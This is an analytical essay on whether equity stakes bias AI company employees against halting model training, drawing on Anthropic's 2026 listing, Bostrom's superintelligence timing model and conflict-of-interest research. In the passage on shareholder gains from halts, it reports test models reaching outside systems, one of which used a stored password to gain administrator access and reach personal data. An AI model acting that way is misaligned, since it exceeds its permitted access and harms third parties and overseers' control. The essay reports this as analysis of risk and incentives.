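A pledge to give shares to charity reduces what an employee personally loses in a halt, but the charity loses instead. Suppose someone with $5 million in shares promises half to charity and the company matches the gift share for share. If a halt cuts the share price by 20 percent, the employee loses $500,000 and the charity loses $1 million. An employee who cares about the charity's money as much as their own therefore has more reason to avoid a halt than a colleague with the same number of shares who promised nothing. They may also find that reason easier to accept, because protecting a donation does not feel greedy.

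### How a halt reaches the share price

Anthropic warned in its filing that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. More than 80 percent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so its revenue depends heavily on timely releases. Since late 2025 it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay regardless of how business is going.

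Delay by itself reduces a company's value only slightly. If investors discount future profits at 12 percent a year, a dollar due in a year is worth about 89 cents now. At that rate, a six-week delay in all future profits would reduce the company's value by about 1.3 percent. A pause that delayed one model while customers kept paying for existing ones would reduce it by less.

A larger fall in the value of employees' equity would probably require rivals to get ahead. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei considers six weeks substantial, because the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic also told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. But none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long, which suggests that a company can recover from losing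 it.

A pause by every developer would remove most of this danger, since no developer could overtake another. In the commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. A month later, the company announced its six-week delay. Mowshowitz may still be right about longer halts, which would give rivals more time to overtake Anthropic.

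Investors may take a halt as evidence that the company has found something dangerous. Amodei could call the November delay proactive, but a company could not easily reassure investors that way if a risk evaluator had ordered the halt against managers' wishes.

If a halt delays a tender offer or a listing, employees have to hold their shares for longer and remain exposed to changes in their value. Employees who were waiting to sell could not avoid the decline when investors' expectations of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in October, amid slower growth and falling prices for AI services.

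### An employee with $5 million in shares

The cost to an individual employee depends mainly on the kind of halt. The example in this table is an employee with $5 million in vested shares, ignoring taxes, and all the percentages are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Event | Assumed fall in share price | Employee's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Short pause by one company | 0.5% | $25,000 |
| Pause by the whole industry | 5% | $250,000 |
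| Long halt by one company | 20% | $1 million |

The short pause costs this employee about as much as two months' pay at the midpoint of the administrative job's salary range, and the long halt costs about as much as six years' pay. The cost of the industry-wide pause falls between the two because it delays every company's revenue, and perhaps makes investors expect tighter regulation, but does not cause customers to switch to a rival.

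Employees at a newly listed company routinely see larger changes in the value of their shares than a short pause would cause. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and closed at just over $97. An employee with $5 million in shares at the opening price had about $4.35 million at the close, 26 times the loss from a short pause. An employee who can live with such swings has no good financial reason to worry about a short pause.

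Colleagues' losses may weigh more heavily than their own on the person who orders a halt. If the halt lowered the value of a $1.5 trillion company by half a percent, the total loss would be $7.5 billion, of which that person would bear only $25,000. By Hill's estimate, about 600 of their colleagues would lose at least $500,000 each.

### How investors reacted to the pauses of 2026

Only one of the 2026 pauses has produced a clear market price. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 8 percent to $99 on 30 November, the day the company announced its training delay. The imaginary employee would have gained roughly $400,000 instead of losing $25,000.

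This doesn't show that investors like halts. Other news may have moved the shares that day, and the price was moving too much for a fall of half a percent to be detectable. Investors also had reason to expect delays. In its filing, Anthropic had already disclosed a pre-training pause of more than a month, and on the day of the listing Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety. If investors had allowed for such pauses when they bought the shares, an actual pause would have given them little new information.

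The listing is a second piece of evidence. Investors could read about the earlier pause before they decided what to pay, and Anthropic still sold its shares above the $70 to $78 range it had proposed. Demand was several times the number of shares on offer. The pause did not deter buyers, though it may have lowered the price they paid.

Mowshowitz estimates from prediction markets that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4 percent on news that its revenue had grown 45 percent in the third quarter, down from 145 percent in the second. Investors who react that way to slower growth would probably object to a halt that visibly reduced sales. None of the 2026 pauses has lasted long enough to test this, so the 20 percent in the table remains a guess.

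### When shareholders gain from a halt

Employees with shares also lose money if their company releases a model that causes a disaster. This gives them a reason to halt that colleagues paid only in cash do not have.

If releasing a model carries a 2 percent chance of a scandal that would cut the share price by 40 percent, the employee with a $5 million stake faces an expected loss of 2 percent of $2 million, or $40,000. A short pause that removed the danger would cost the employee $25,000, so pausing is the better financial choice. If the chance of a scandal is only 1 percent, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and release is the better choice. These percentages are also assumptions.

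In general, a halt pays when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a scandal that the halt would prevent, *L* is the fall in the share price if the scandal happens, and *c* is the fall that the halt causes. If the scandal would cut the share price by 40 percent, the short pause pays when *p* is above 1.25 percent, the industry-wide pause when it is above 12.5 percent, and the long halt when it is above 50 percent. If a halt would remove only half of the danger, each threshold doubles.

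The rule does not depend on the size of the employee's stake. If they care only about share value, someone with $50,000 in shares and someone with $50 million should favour the same halts, though the second has far more to gain or lose. Under the rule, equity gives employees a reason to support a short halt when a scandal is fairly likely and to oppose a long halt when a scandal is unlikely.

How often equity favours halting depends on whether safety failures lower the share price, and the evidence from Anthropic suggests they may not. Its filing revealed that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One of them used a stored password to gain administrator access to another organisation's system and reached an individual's personal data. Investors learned of this together with the training pause, and they still paid more than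 the proposed price range. A scandal would presumably have to be much worse to cut the price by 40 percent.

Employees are also exposed to other companies' mistakes. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any developer's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Halting a model at Anthropic would not prevent a careless release elsewhere. Shareholders therefore have some reason to want rules that bind every developer, even if they would oppose a long halt at their own company.

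Shareholders' interest in avoiding disaster is weakest when the possible harm is greatest, because they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic told investors the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Much of that harm would fall on people who own no part of the company.

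Suppose a release carries a one in a thousand chance of a catastrophe that would kill many people and make the company worthless. The employee with $5 million in shares has an expected loss of $5,000, a fifth of what a short pause would cost. An employee who considered only the value of their shares, and not the risk to their own life and other people's, would favor releasing the model.

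## Whether catastrophic AI risk is a personal danger to employees

Some AI employees would dispute the argument's second premise, that their work puts them in no bodily danger. Several researchers at the leading companies believe that AI could kill everyone, including the people who build it. If they are right, an employee who halts a dangerous model may be saving their own life, just as a refinery worker who halts dangerous work may be.

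### What researchers at the companies believe

Around 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade ends, according to Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added, "No other human activity poses this level of danger," as quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

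Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) mentions estimates of 20 percent and sometimes far higher.

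Financial Express (2026) quotes Hubinger's clarification that the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which could emerge once models start improving their successors. An employee who shares his view would have little reason to fear for their life when deciding whether to support an ordinary halt in 2026, but might have more reason a few years later.

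It is hard to say how many employees share it. Coxon complained that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." Nolan also cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When respondents were asked specifically about this happening because humans lost control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent. The narrower question should not produce the higher number, so many respondents probably had no firm figure in mind.

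### Why the danger differs from a scaffold's

If Hubinger's estimate is correct, AI is far more dangerous to an engineer than construction work is to a builder. Roughly ten in 100,000 US construction workers die of injuries at work each year, or about 0.1 percent over a decade. His figure is at least a hundred times higher.

But the engineer would be in the same danger without the job. Coxon has left the industry and is as exposed to a catastrophe as he was before, and people who never worked in it are just as exposed. A builder who climbs down from a loose scaffold is out of danger even if the rest of the crew stays up. An AI employee who declines their own part of the work is still just as likely to die in a shared catastrophe. A right to refuse therefore gives them no protection from it, and only stopping the work itself could help.

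The motive to stop depends on how much stopping would reduce the danger, which may be very little even when the danger is large. Suppose a risk evaluator thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that a new model would lead to human extinction. They think there is one chance in ten that a halt would give colleagues time to find and fix the flaw and, if they did, one chance in ten that no rival would release a model with the same flaw. By these estimates, a halt would reduce the evaluator's own risk of death by one chance in 100,000 (1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10).

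The last of these steps is hard for a single company to influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), notes that a pause by the leading developer lasts only until a competitor catches up. He adds that a rival might agree to stop too if the case for precautions were very clear. A halt backed by convincing public evidence could therefore do more for the employee's own safety than a quiet one.

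Some employees may even think that a halt would put them in more danger, a worry that a builder climbing down from an unsafe scaffold does not have. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. If a careless rival took the lead during a halt, the halt might make the person who ordered it more likely to die.

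The second premise therefore holds, with a qualification. The job itself adds no bodily danger, but an employee who fears a shared catastrophe has some selfish reason to halt work. The strength of that reason depends mostly on what they expect competitors to do.

### The selfish case for speed

Self-preservation can also be a reason to develop AI faster. Bostrom argues that nearly everyone alive today would die within decades without superintelligence, which might prevent this by curing disease and ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

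His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live without superintelligence. He assumes that if people survive the launch, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent.

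The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same rule would permit a risk of no more than a third. The model also counts only people alive now, and it gives the thousandth year of a life the same weight as the fortieth.

A more realistic choice is between launching now and launching later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's model, people have a 2.5 percent chance of dying from other causes in each year of waiting. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 10 percent, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting then lowers the launch risk by one percentage point, which is less than the 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, so launching at once is the better choice in the model. If research halved the risk every year, the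 best wait under Bostrom's formula would be about 19 months.

Small changes in the assumptions change the best launch date for superintelligence. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research removing a tenth of it each year, the best delay is about eight months. For someone who discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year, the best delay is 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good as life before it, the best choice is to launch immediately.

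Even so, Bostrom's argument supports some halts. In his fuller model, developers move quickly until they have a system capable enough to deploy, then often pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. Researchers would learn most about the dangers during that pause, because they could study the actual system. He also models safety tests, which allow a quick launch when the results are good and a longer wait when they are bad. He notes that the tests are valuable only if decision-makers let the results change their plans. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

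The selfish case for speed is also weaker for many AI employees than for the average person. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while those who are comfortable and healthy have less reason to hurry. Coxon is 27, and a healthy person in their twenties, with a 0.07 percent risk of dying each year, has about one chance in 12,000 of dying during a six-week delay. If a halt postponed superintelligence by six weeks, it would improve that person's chances of reaching it alive as long as it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in 12,000. If that risk started at 10 percent, the required reduction would be less than a thousandth of it.

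A halt by one company would probably delay superintelligence by much less than the length of the halt, because rivals would continue. Competition thus weakens both selfish arguments, since a halt that does little to prevent the catastrophe probably does little to delay the cure for ageing either.

### Replies to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations and the many living people who care about them. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. He also thinks that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a condition that Bostrom does not discuss.

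Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be in more of a hurry than Coxon. He is not, which is consistent with Bostrom's caveat that people's preferences may differ from their narrow self-interest, for instance because they have grandchildren.

Some readers of the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also objected that its assumptions settle the answer in advance, because people should obviously gamble on AI if only AI can save them from death and only people now alive count. Bostrom replied that working out what follows from a moral view is useful even if the view is not the whole truth. Others complained that he had not estimated how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. He agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer wait.

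One reader tested how much the argument depends on selfishness by recalculating the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and research removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19 percent to 6 percent. In all of Bostrom's basic scenarios, the launch moved back by at least four years.

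This reply matters most for the behaviour of employees. Bostrom's model describes the incentives of someone who cares only about how long people now alive will live, but few people care only about that. Fairly modest concern for future generations is enough to favour waiting over hurrying. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

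### Survival against money

Economists compare survival with money using the *value of a statistical life*, the amount people pay or accept for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their risk of dying next year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

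The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million for the value of a statistical life. The US health department uses $14.1 million for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, 2026).

If an employee's life is valued at $14 million, a halt that lowers their own risk of death by one in a million is worth $14 to them, and one that lowers it by one in 10,000 is worth $1,400. The imaginary employee with $5 million in shares would lose $25,000 in a short pause and $1 million in a long halt by one company. For survival alone to outweigh these losses, the short pause would have to lower the employee's risk of death by about 0.18 percentage points, or one in 560, and the long halt by about 7 percentage points.

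One halt is unlikely to achieve either reduction. If the total risk over the next decade is 10 percent, the short pause would have to remove nearly a fiftieth of it and the long halt more than two-thirds. The risk evaluator who expected a reduction of one in 100,000 would give up $25,000 for $140 worth of safety. A builder who leaves a scaffold with a one in 1,000 chance of killing them gets $14,000 worth of safety and may lose a day's pay.

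AI company employees are much richer than the average American, and richer people will usually pay more for safety. Kearsley assumes that the value of a statistical life rises in proportion to income. If that also holds between individuals, someone who earns ten times the average would value their own life at $140 million. The short pause would then need to lower their risk by only one in 5,600, but that is still a far larger reduction than the evaluator expected.

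### Adding concern for other people

If the halt lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million, it also prevents 8,000 deaths on average among the roughly 8 billion other people. To accept a $25,000 loss for that, an employee would have to value each stranger's life at only about $3, compared with $14 million for their own.

The table gives the equivalent figures for smaller hazards. These figures leave out the employee's own survival and apply only if the halt removes the hazard completely.

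| Hazard removed by the halt | Expected deaths prevented | Value of a stranger's life, relative to one's own, that outweighs $25,000 | The same for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 chance of one death | 0.001 | 1.8 times | 71 times |
| One in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths | 1 | 1/560 | 1/14 |
| One in a million chance of extinction | 8,000 | 1/4.5 million | 1/112,000 |

In the first row, an employee who cared about a stranger as much as about themselves would value the halt at $14,000, less than the $25,000 it costs them, so they could knowingly choose the money without being unusually selfish. In the third row, almost anyone who cares about strangers at all should be willing to lose $25,000, and most people should probably be willing to lose $1 million.

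Employees might also count the losses of all Anthropic's shareholders, which would be about $7.5 billion in a short pause. At $14 million each, 8,000 lives are worth $112 billion, so the short pause would still be worthwhile. A 20 percent fall in the company's value would cost shareholders $300 billion, and the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by nearly three in a million to be worthwhile.

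### Weak points in the calculation

The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals, so it may be a poor guide to large ones. EPA warns that it is not what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. Many people who accept a slightly dangerous job for higher pay would refuse $1 million for a 7 percent chance of dying, so the threshold for the long halt is probably too high.

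The usual figure is even less suited to extinction. An employee who died in a global catastrophe would also lose their family and friends, and nobody would be left to inherit their money or continue their work. The figure leaves out these losses and any concern for future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for halting. The comparison with $25,000 hardly depends on the $14 million, since it requires only that a stranger's life be worth more than $3.

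The probabilities are a more serious problem. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, and people often treat chances that small as zero. Their concern also tends to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. An employee who rounds the benefit down to zero will see only the $25,000 loss. The employee would then decide based on money, but may never have consciously weighed it against anyone's life.

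A halt could also cause deaths by delaying a useful technology. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day worldwide from disease, ageing and other causes. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, little more than the number lost in an hour. If superintelligence would prevent most of the daily deaths, a halt that lowered the risk by that much but postponed superintelligence by two hours would cause more deaths than it prevented among people alive today. To justify a six-week postponement, a halt would have to lower the risk by about one in 1,100.

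Anyone who doubts that superintelligence would soon abolish most deaths, or who gives weight to future generations, can reject that conclusion. Still, concern for others does not automatically favour a halt. An unselfish employee with no shares might oppose one because they expect great benefits from AI.

### Where an equity stake could still matter

When the possible harm is vast, employees who explicitly weigh it against their own financial loss will usually find the loss too small to decide the matter. Suppose they value a stranger's life at only one ten-thousandth of their own, or $1,400. If they think a halt has no other important effects, they should still give up $25,000 for it unless they believe it would lower the risk of extinction by less than one in 450 million.

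The size of a halt's effect matters much less to an employee's decision than whether they think it helps or harms. An employee who became more optimistic and lowered their estimate of the benefit from one in a million to one in ten million should still halt the work. Their decision could change if they came to believe that the halt would achieve nothing, or that it would increase the danger by letting a careless rival take the lead.

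An equity stake would therefore have to influence employees mainly by changing what they believe about the risk or about the effect of a halt. That influence is hard to detect because some of the beliefs that favor continuing may be true. Marks says companies keep building partly because of commercial pressure and partly because they fear less responsible competitors. An employee who opposes a halt for the second reason would give the same explanation whether they had judged the competitors correctly or had accepted the claim too easily because a halt would cost them money.

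For smaller hazards, such as a flaw that might harm a few customers, employees' financial interests can still conflict directly with their concern for others. Many of risk evaluators' decisions will involve hazards like these.

Interests other than money can also affect beliefs. Häggström worries that Bostrom's paper will encourage motivated reasoning in Amodei, who he thinks wants glory more than profit. If Häggström is right about Amodei's motives, taking away an executive's shares would remove only part of the pressure to believe that work should continue.

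## How financial stakes affect judgement and willingness to report

Part of the argument's fourth premise is that an equity stake influences decisions to halt work, either by changing what employees believe about a model or by keeping them quiet about a danger they see. These effects call for different remedies. Protection from retaliation can help an employee who is afraid to report a danger, but not one who sincerely believes there is none. Research on lawsuits, auditors and mortgage bankers mostly concerns belief, while research on accounting fraud and product recalls mostly concerns conduct.

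### Two readings of one case file

Most of the trouble with conflicts of interest comes from unintentional bias rather than corruption, according to Ethical Systems' research overview, *Conflicts of Interest*. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews the clearest experiments, in which Babcock, Loewenstein and their co-authors studied *self-serving bias*, the tendency to see whatever benefits oneself as fair or likely.

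Participants played either the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with $100,000 at stake. Both sides read the same case file, guessed what a real judge had awarded, and then tried to settle. Plaintiffs guessed higher than defendants, even though an accurate guess earned a bonus. About 28 percent of the pairs failed to settle, which cost both sides money. When participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file, the failure rate fell to 6 percent.

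Participants got their roles at random, so the role must have caused the difference. The timing also suggests that people who already know their side pay more attention to the facts that help it, and that those facts then dominate their estimate. An AI employee always knows about their shares before reading a test report, so they are in the same position as the participants who more often failed to settle.

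Having people list the weaknesses of their own case can reduce the bias. When participants in another of the experiments did this first, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. A developer could similarly have a model's builders write down the best case for a halt before they decide whether to release it. But the students in these experiments had held their roles for less than an hour, and researchers who have spent years on a model may find the exercise harder.

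Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Each side tended to choose comparison districts that supported its own position. These were experienced negotiators arguing over real salaries, so the bias also appears outside the laboratory, though a field study of this kind gives weaker evidence of cause than an experiment.

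### Auditors and the companies that hire them

A risk evaluator's position resembles an auditor's, because the company that wants the approval also pays for the check. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors from the largest US accounting firms five problems that the accounting rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor. The rest read that they worked for an investor considering investing in the company. All judged whether the company's accounts complied with the rules.

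Auditors who imagined working for the company approved 29 percent of the accounts, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. Over five problems, that is one extra approval for every two or three auditors. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference could have been due to chance.

The auditors in the experiment gained nothing by approving the accounts and did not have to justify their decisions to a client. They also had unusual reasons to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". A difference of eight percentage points under those conditions is hard to dismiss. If risk evaluators shifted by the same amount, about eight more of every hundred borderline models would pass.

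However, the experiment changed whom the auditors worked for, not how much money they stood to make, so it supports a worry about employees in general more directly than one about shareholders.

### Pay against loyalty

Moore and colleagues tried to separate the two influences in a second experiment, with 112 people from the area around two Pittsburgh universities. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of a company, and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors.

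Sellers' agents privately valued the company at an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although both had read the same information and would have earned more by being accurate. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's.

Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with further business. The agents' role influenced their private estimates, but the way they were paid had no significant effect on those estimates. Pay did affect the advice they gave their clients. About half of the agents on the first two pay schemes endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, but only 17 percent of those hoping for further business did so, and most of the changes they suggested made the client's figure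 more extreme.

A third experiment, in which every agent received the flat fee, produced the same kind of gap in private estimates. The agents also judged their own accuracy poorly. Some 57 percent bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25 percent were right.

Moore and colleagues suggest that money may distort belief less than loyalty does because it gives people an obvious excuse for what they argue. Someone paid to argue for a high price can tell themselves that they did it for the money and keep their real opinion, but someone who argues out of loyalty has no such excuse and may change their opinion to fit what they said.

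This result counts against the fourth premise. If the same holds at AI companies, an evaluator's loyalty to colleagues could distort their view of a model more than their shares do, and paying them in cash instead of shares would leave much of the bias in place. But each pay scheme had fewer than 20 agents, too few to reveal a moderate effect, and the sums were only a few dollars. The result therefore doesn't show how people judge evidence when several million dollars are at stake.

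The psychology also gives a reason to doubt that punishment would help, because a penalty can deter someone who knowingly distorts a judgement but not someone who believes the judgement is correct. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term *moral seduction* for the way professionals become compromised without realising it. Timing and distance make this worse, since auditors know their clients personally, while the investors who rely on the audit are strangers and any prosecution is remote. A risk evaluator likewise knows the colleagues who are waiting for a release, and perhaps the date when everyone can next sell shares, while the people the model might harm are unknown and the harm may never happen.

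### What mortgage bankers did with their own money

Large sums were at stake in the US housing boom, when banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. After the crash of 2007 to 2009, many people assumed that the bankers had known the loans were bad and sold them anyway. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at how the bankers had bought and sold their own homes. A banker could mislead clients about the housing market, but one who expected a crash would have had a financial reason not to buy a second home.

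They took 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of the securities industry's main conference in 2006 and traced their property dealings in public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders, many of them at similar firms, and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The table gives simple averages of the yearly rates for 2004 to 2006, the last years of the boom.

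| Group | Homes sold without a replacement, per 100 homeowners a year | Extra homes bought or moves to a dearer home, per 100 homeowners a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities managers | 3.1 | 9.7 |
| Stock analysts | 4.5 | 7.2 |
| Lawyers | 3.8 | 6.6 |

The managers neither sold more property nor bought less than the other two groups, although managers who foresaw the crash should have done both. The gap in purchases was widest in 2005, when the managers made about seven more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts, after adjustment for age and for homes already owned. Their property dealings over the whole decade also did significantly worse than those of the other two groups.

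Rising bonuses explain some of the buying. The managers' average income at the time of a purchase rose by 37 percent between the early 2000s and the boom, compared with 16 percent for the analysts. But managers who expected a crash should also have expected their bonuses to stop, and so bought less expensive homes relative to their income. Cheng and colleagues found little sign of this, though their income data were rough. The managers later sold many of the homes they had bought in the boom, which suggests they had overestimated how long their high incomes would last.

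The study is good evidence of what the managers believed, but weak evidence of why they believed it. Cheng and colleagues could not see whether any managers had bet against housing in other ways, and they say their tests do not distinguish between the possible causes of the optimism. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available. People who were already optimistic about housing may also have been more likely to choose that career. Managers who worked for sellers of the securities did particularly badly with their own homes. This is what one would expect if their business had biased them, but optimists might also have preferred those jobs.

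AI companies have the same selection problem. People who expect advanced AI to go well are presumably more willing to join a company that builds it, and would be slow to halt a model even if they owned no equity.

A right to halt work might have made no difference at a mortgage desk, because a manager with full authority to stop a sale and complete protection from reprisal would still have needed to think that something was wrong. Using people's personal finances to test whether their beliefs are sincere would be hard for the worst AI risks. A banker who feared a crash could sell a house, but an AI researcher who fears a global catastrophe cannot escape it by selling anything. Continuing to buy property and save for a pension therefore reveals little about what the researcher expects.

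### Why disclosing a stake may not help

People usually respond to a conflict of interest by declaring it, so that others can allow for it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore criticised this approach in a 2002 article on auditing. According to Martin's summary, they argued that investors cannot accurately adjust for a conflict that an auditor has disclosed, and that disclosure may increase the auditor's bias.

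Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested the idea in an experiment. Participants saw a jar of coins briefly and from a distance, then guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who had examined the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. Guessers discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

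Two explanations fit this result. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers who have given fair warning may feel free to pursue their own interests. A conscientious risk evaluator would avoid the first, which requires deliberate calculation, but the second could affect people who think of themselves as honest.

Disclosure has a further weakness inside an AI company. If an evaluator declares $2 million in shares and then reports that a model is safe, the executives who read the report can't tell whether the shares changed the conclusion, or by how much. They already knew that almost everyone on the staff owns shares, and they own shares themselves. A declaration would be more useful before the evaluation, when the company could still choose someone else to do it.

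### Stock options and silence about fraud

Employees who know about a danger may still decide not to report it. The closest study of how equity affects that decision is *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016). It examined 663 companies that shareholders had sued between 1996 and 2011 for allegedly publishing false accounts. False accounts usually inflate the share price, and the price often falls when the truth comes out. Stock options therefore give employees a reason to keep quiet, as Fortune (2017) explained in its report on the study.

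According to Posner (2016), the companies gave ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49 percent of the companies' shares each year during the alleged misreporting, compared with 1.62 percent in a control group. The same companies had granted 2.17 percent before the misreporting began, and they granted 1.67 percent after it became public.

Companies where no employee blew the whistle also granted more options during the misreporting. Their grants covered 2.44 percent of their shares, 78 percent more than the 1.37 percent at companies with a whistleblower. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14 percent of the shares compared with 3.47 percent. Most of these cases came before the US government offered large rewards for reporting securities fraud, so employees had little to gain financially by speaking up.

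These differences are large, but they do not establish that options kept employees quiet. Call and colleagues describe their evidence as "circumstantial" because they could not observe why any employee spoke or stayed quiet. Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the paper, found the evidence puzzling in several respects and called for research to rule out other explanations. For example, young, fast-growing companies may grant many options and also employ people who trust the founders. It would also be strange for a company to buy silence by giving options to thousands of employees when only a few in the finance department could know about a fraud.

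The figures also don't show whether employees with many options knew about the fraud and kept quiet, or looked at odd numbers and found an innocent explanation.

The comparison with a halt is also imperfect, because exposing a fraud costs shareholders more than a short halt probably would. Another study examined share prices around the first press reports on 81 companies that whistleblowers exposed between 1989 and 2004. According to the University of Georgia, returns over five days were 2.84 percent lower than at other companies, and 7.3 percent lower where the allegation concerned manipulated earnings. The imaginary employee with $5 million in shares would lose $142,000 in the first case and $365,000 in the second, compared with $25,000 from the short pause in the earlier example. If options do discourage whistleblowing, they may therefore discourage a short halt much less.

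*Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management* (Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western, 2019) found that companies did more to make their earnings look better when they gave ordinary employees more stock options. They did so through business decisions, such as cutting or postponing spending, rather than through bookkeeping. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company more closely.

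That result may be more relevant to AI companies than fraud is. A team that postpones a slow safety test to meet a release date breaks no law and deceives nobody, much like a factory that puts off maintenance until the next quarter. The study shows only a correlation between options and such decisions, but Holderness and colleagues checked whether a shortage of cash or an overvalued share price could explain it, and neither did.

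### When the options vest

Call and colleagues could not examine vesting, which may matter more for a new recruit than the size of the stake. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson tested the effect of vesting in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, using an experiment with 211 participants. They varied whether a person's options would vest soon or much later, and whether those options were worth anything at the current share price. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report a fraud.

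Among people close to vesting, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones, while the reverse was true among people far from vesting. This contradicts a simple theory of self-interest, which would predict the most silence among people whose valuable options were about to vest.

Scheetz and colleagues offer two explanations. People who are close to receiving a valuable stake may want to stop a fraud before it destroys the company, and they may also plan to sell their stake first. Half of the participants who held options in real life said they would sell if they discovered a fraud and had the chance, which would be illegal insider trading.

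If the second explanation is right, the result would probably not carry over to Anthropic, where many employees have valuable stakes but preset trading plans would stop them from selling quickly before a halt. Recent recruits differ in that much of their valuable equity is years from vesting, a combination that was associated with less willingness to report.

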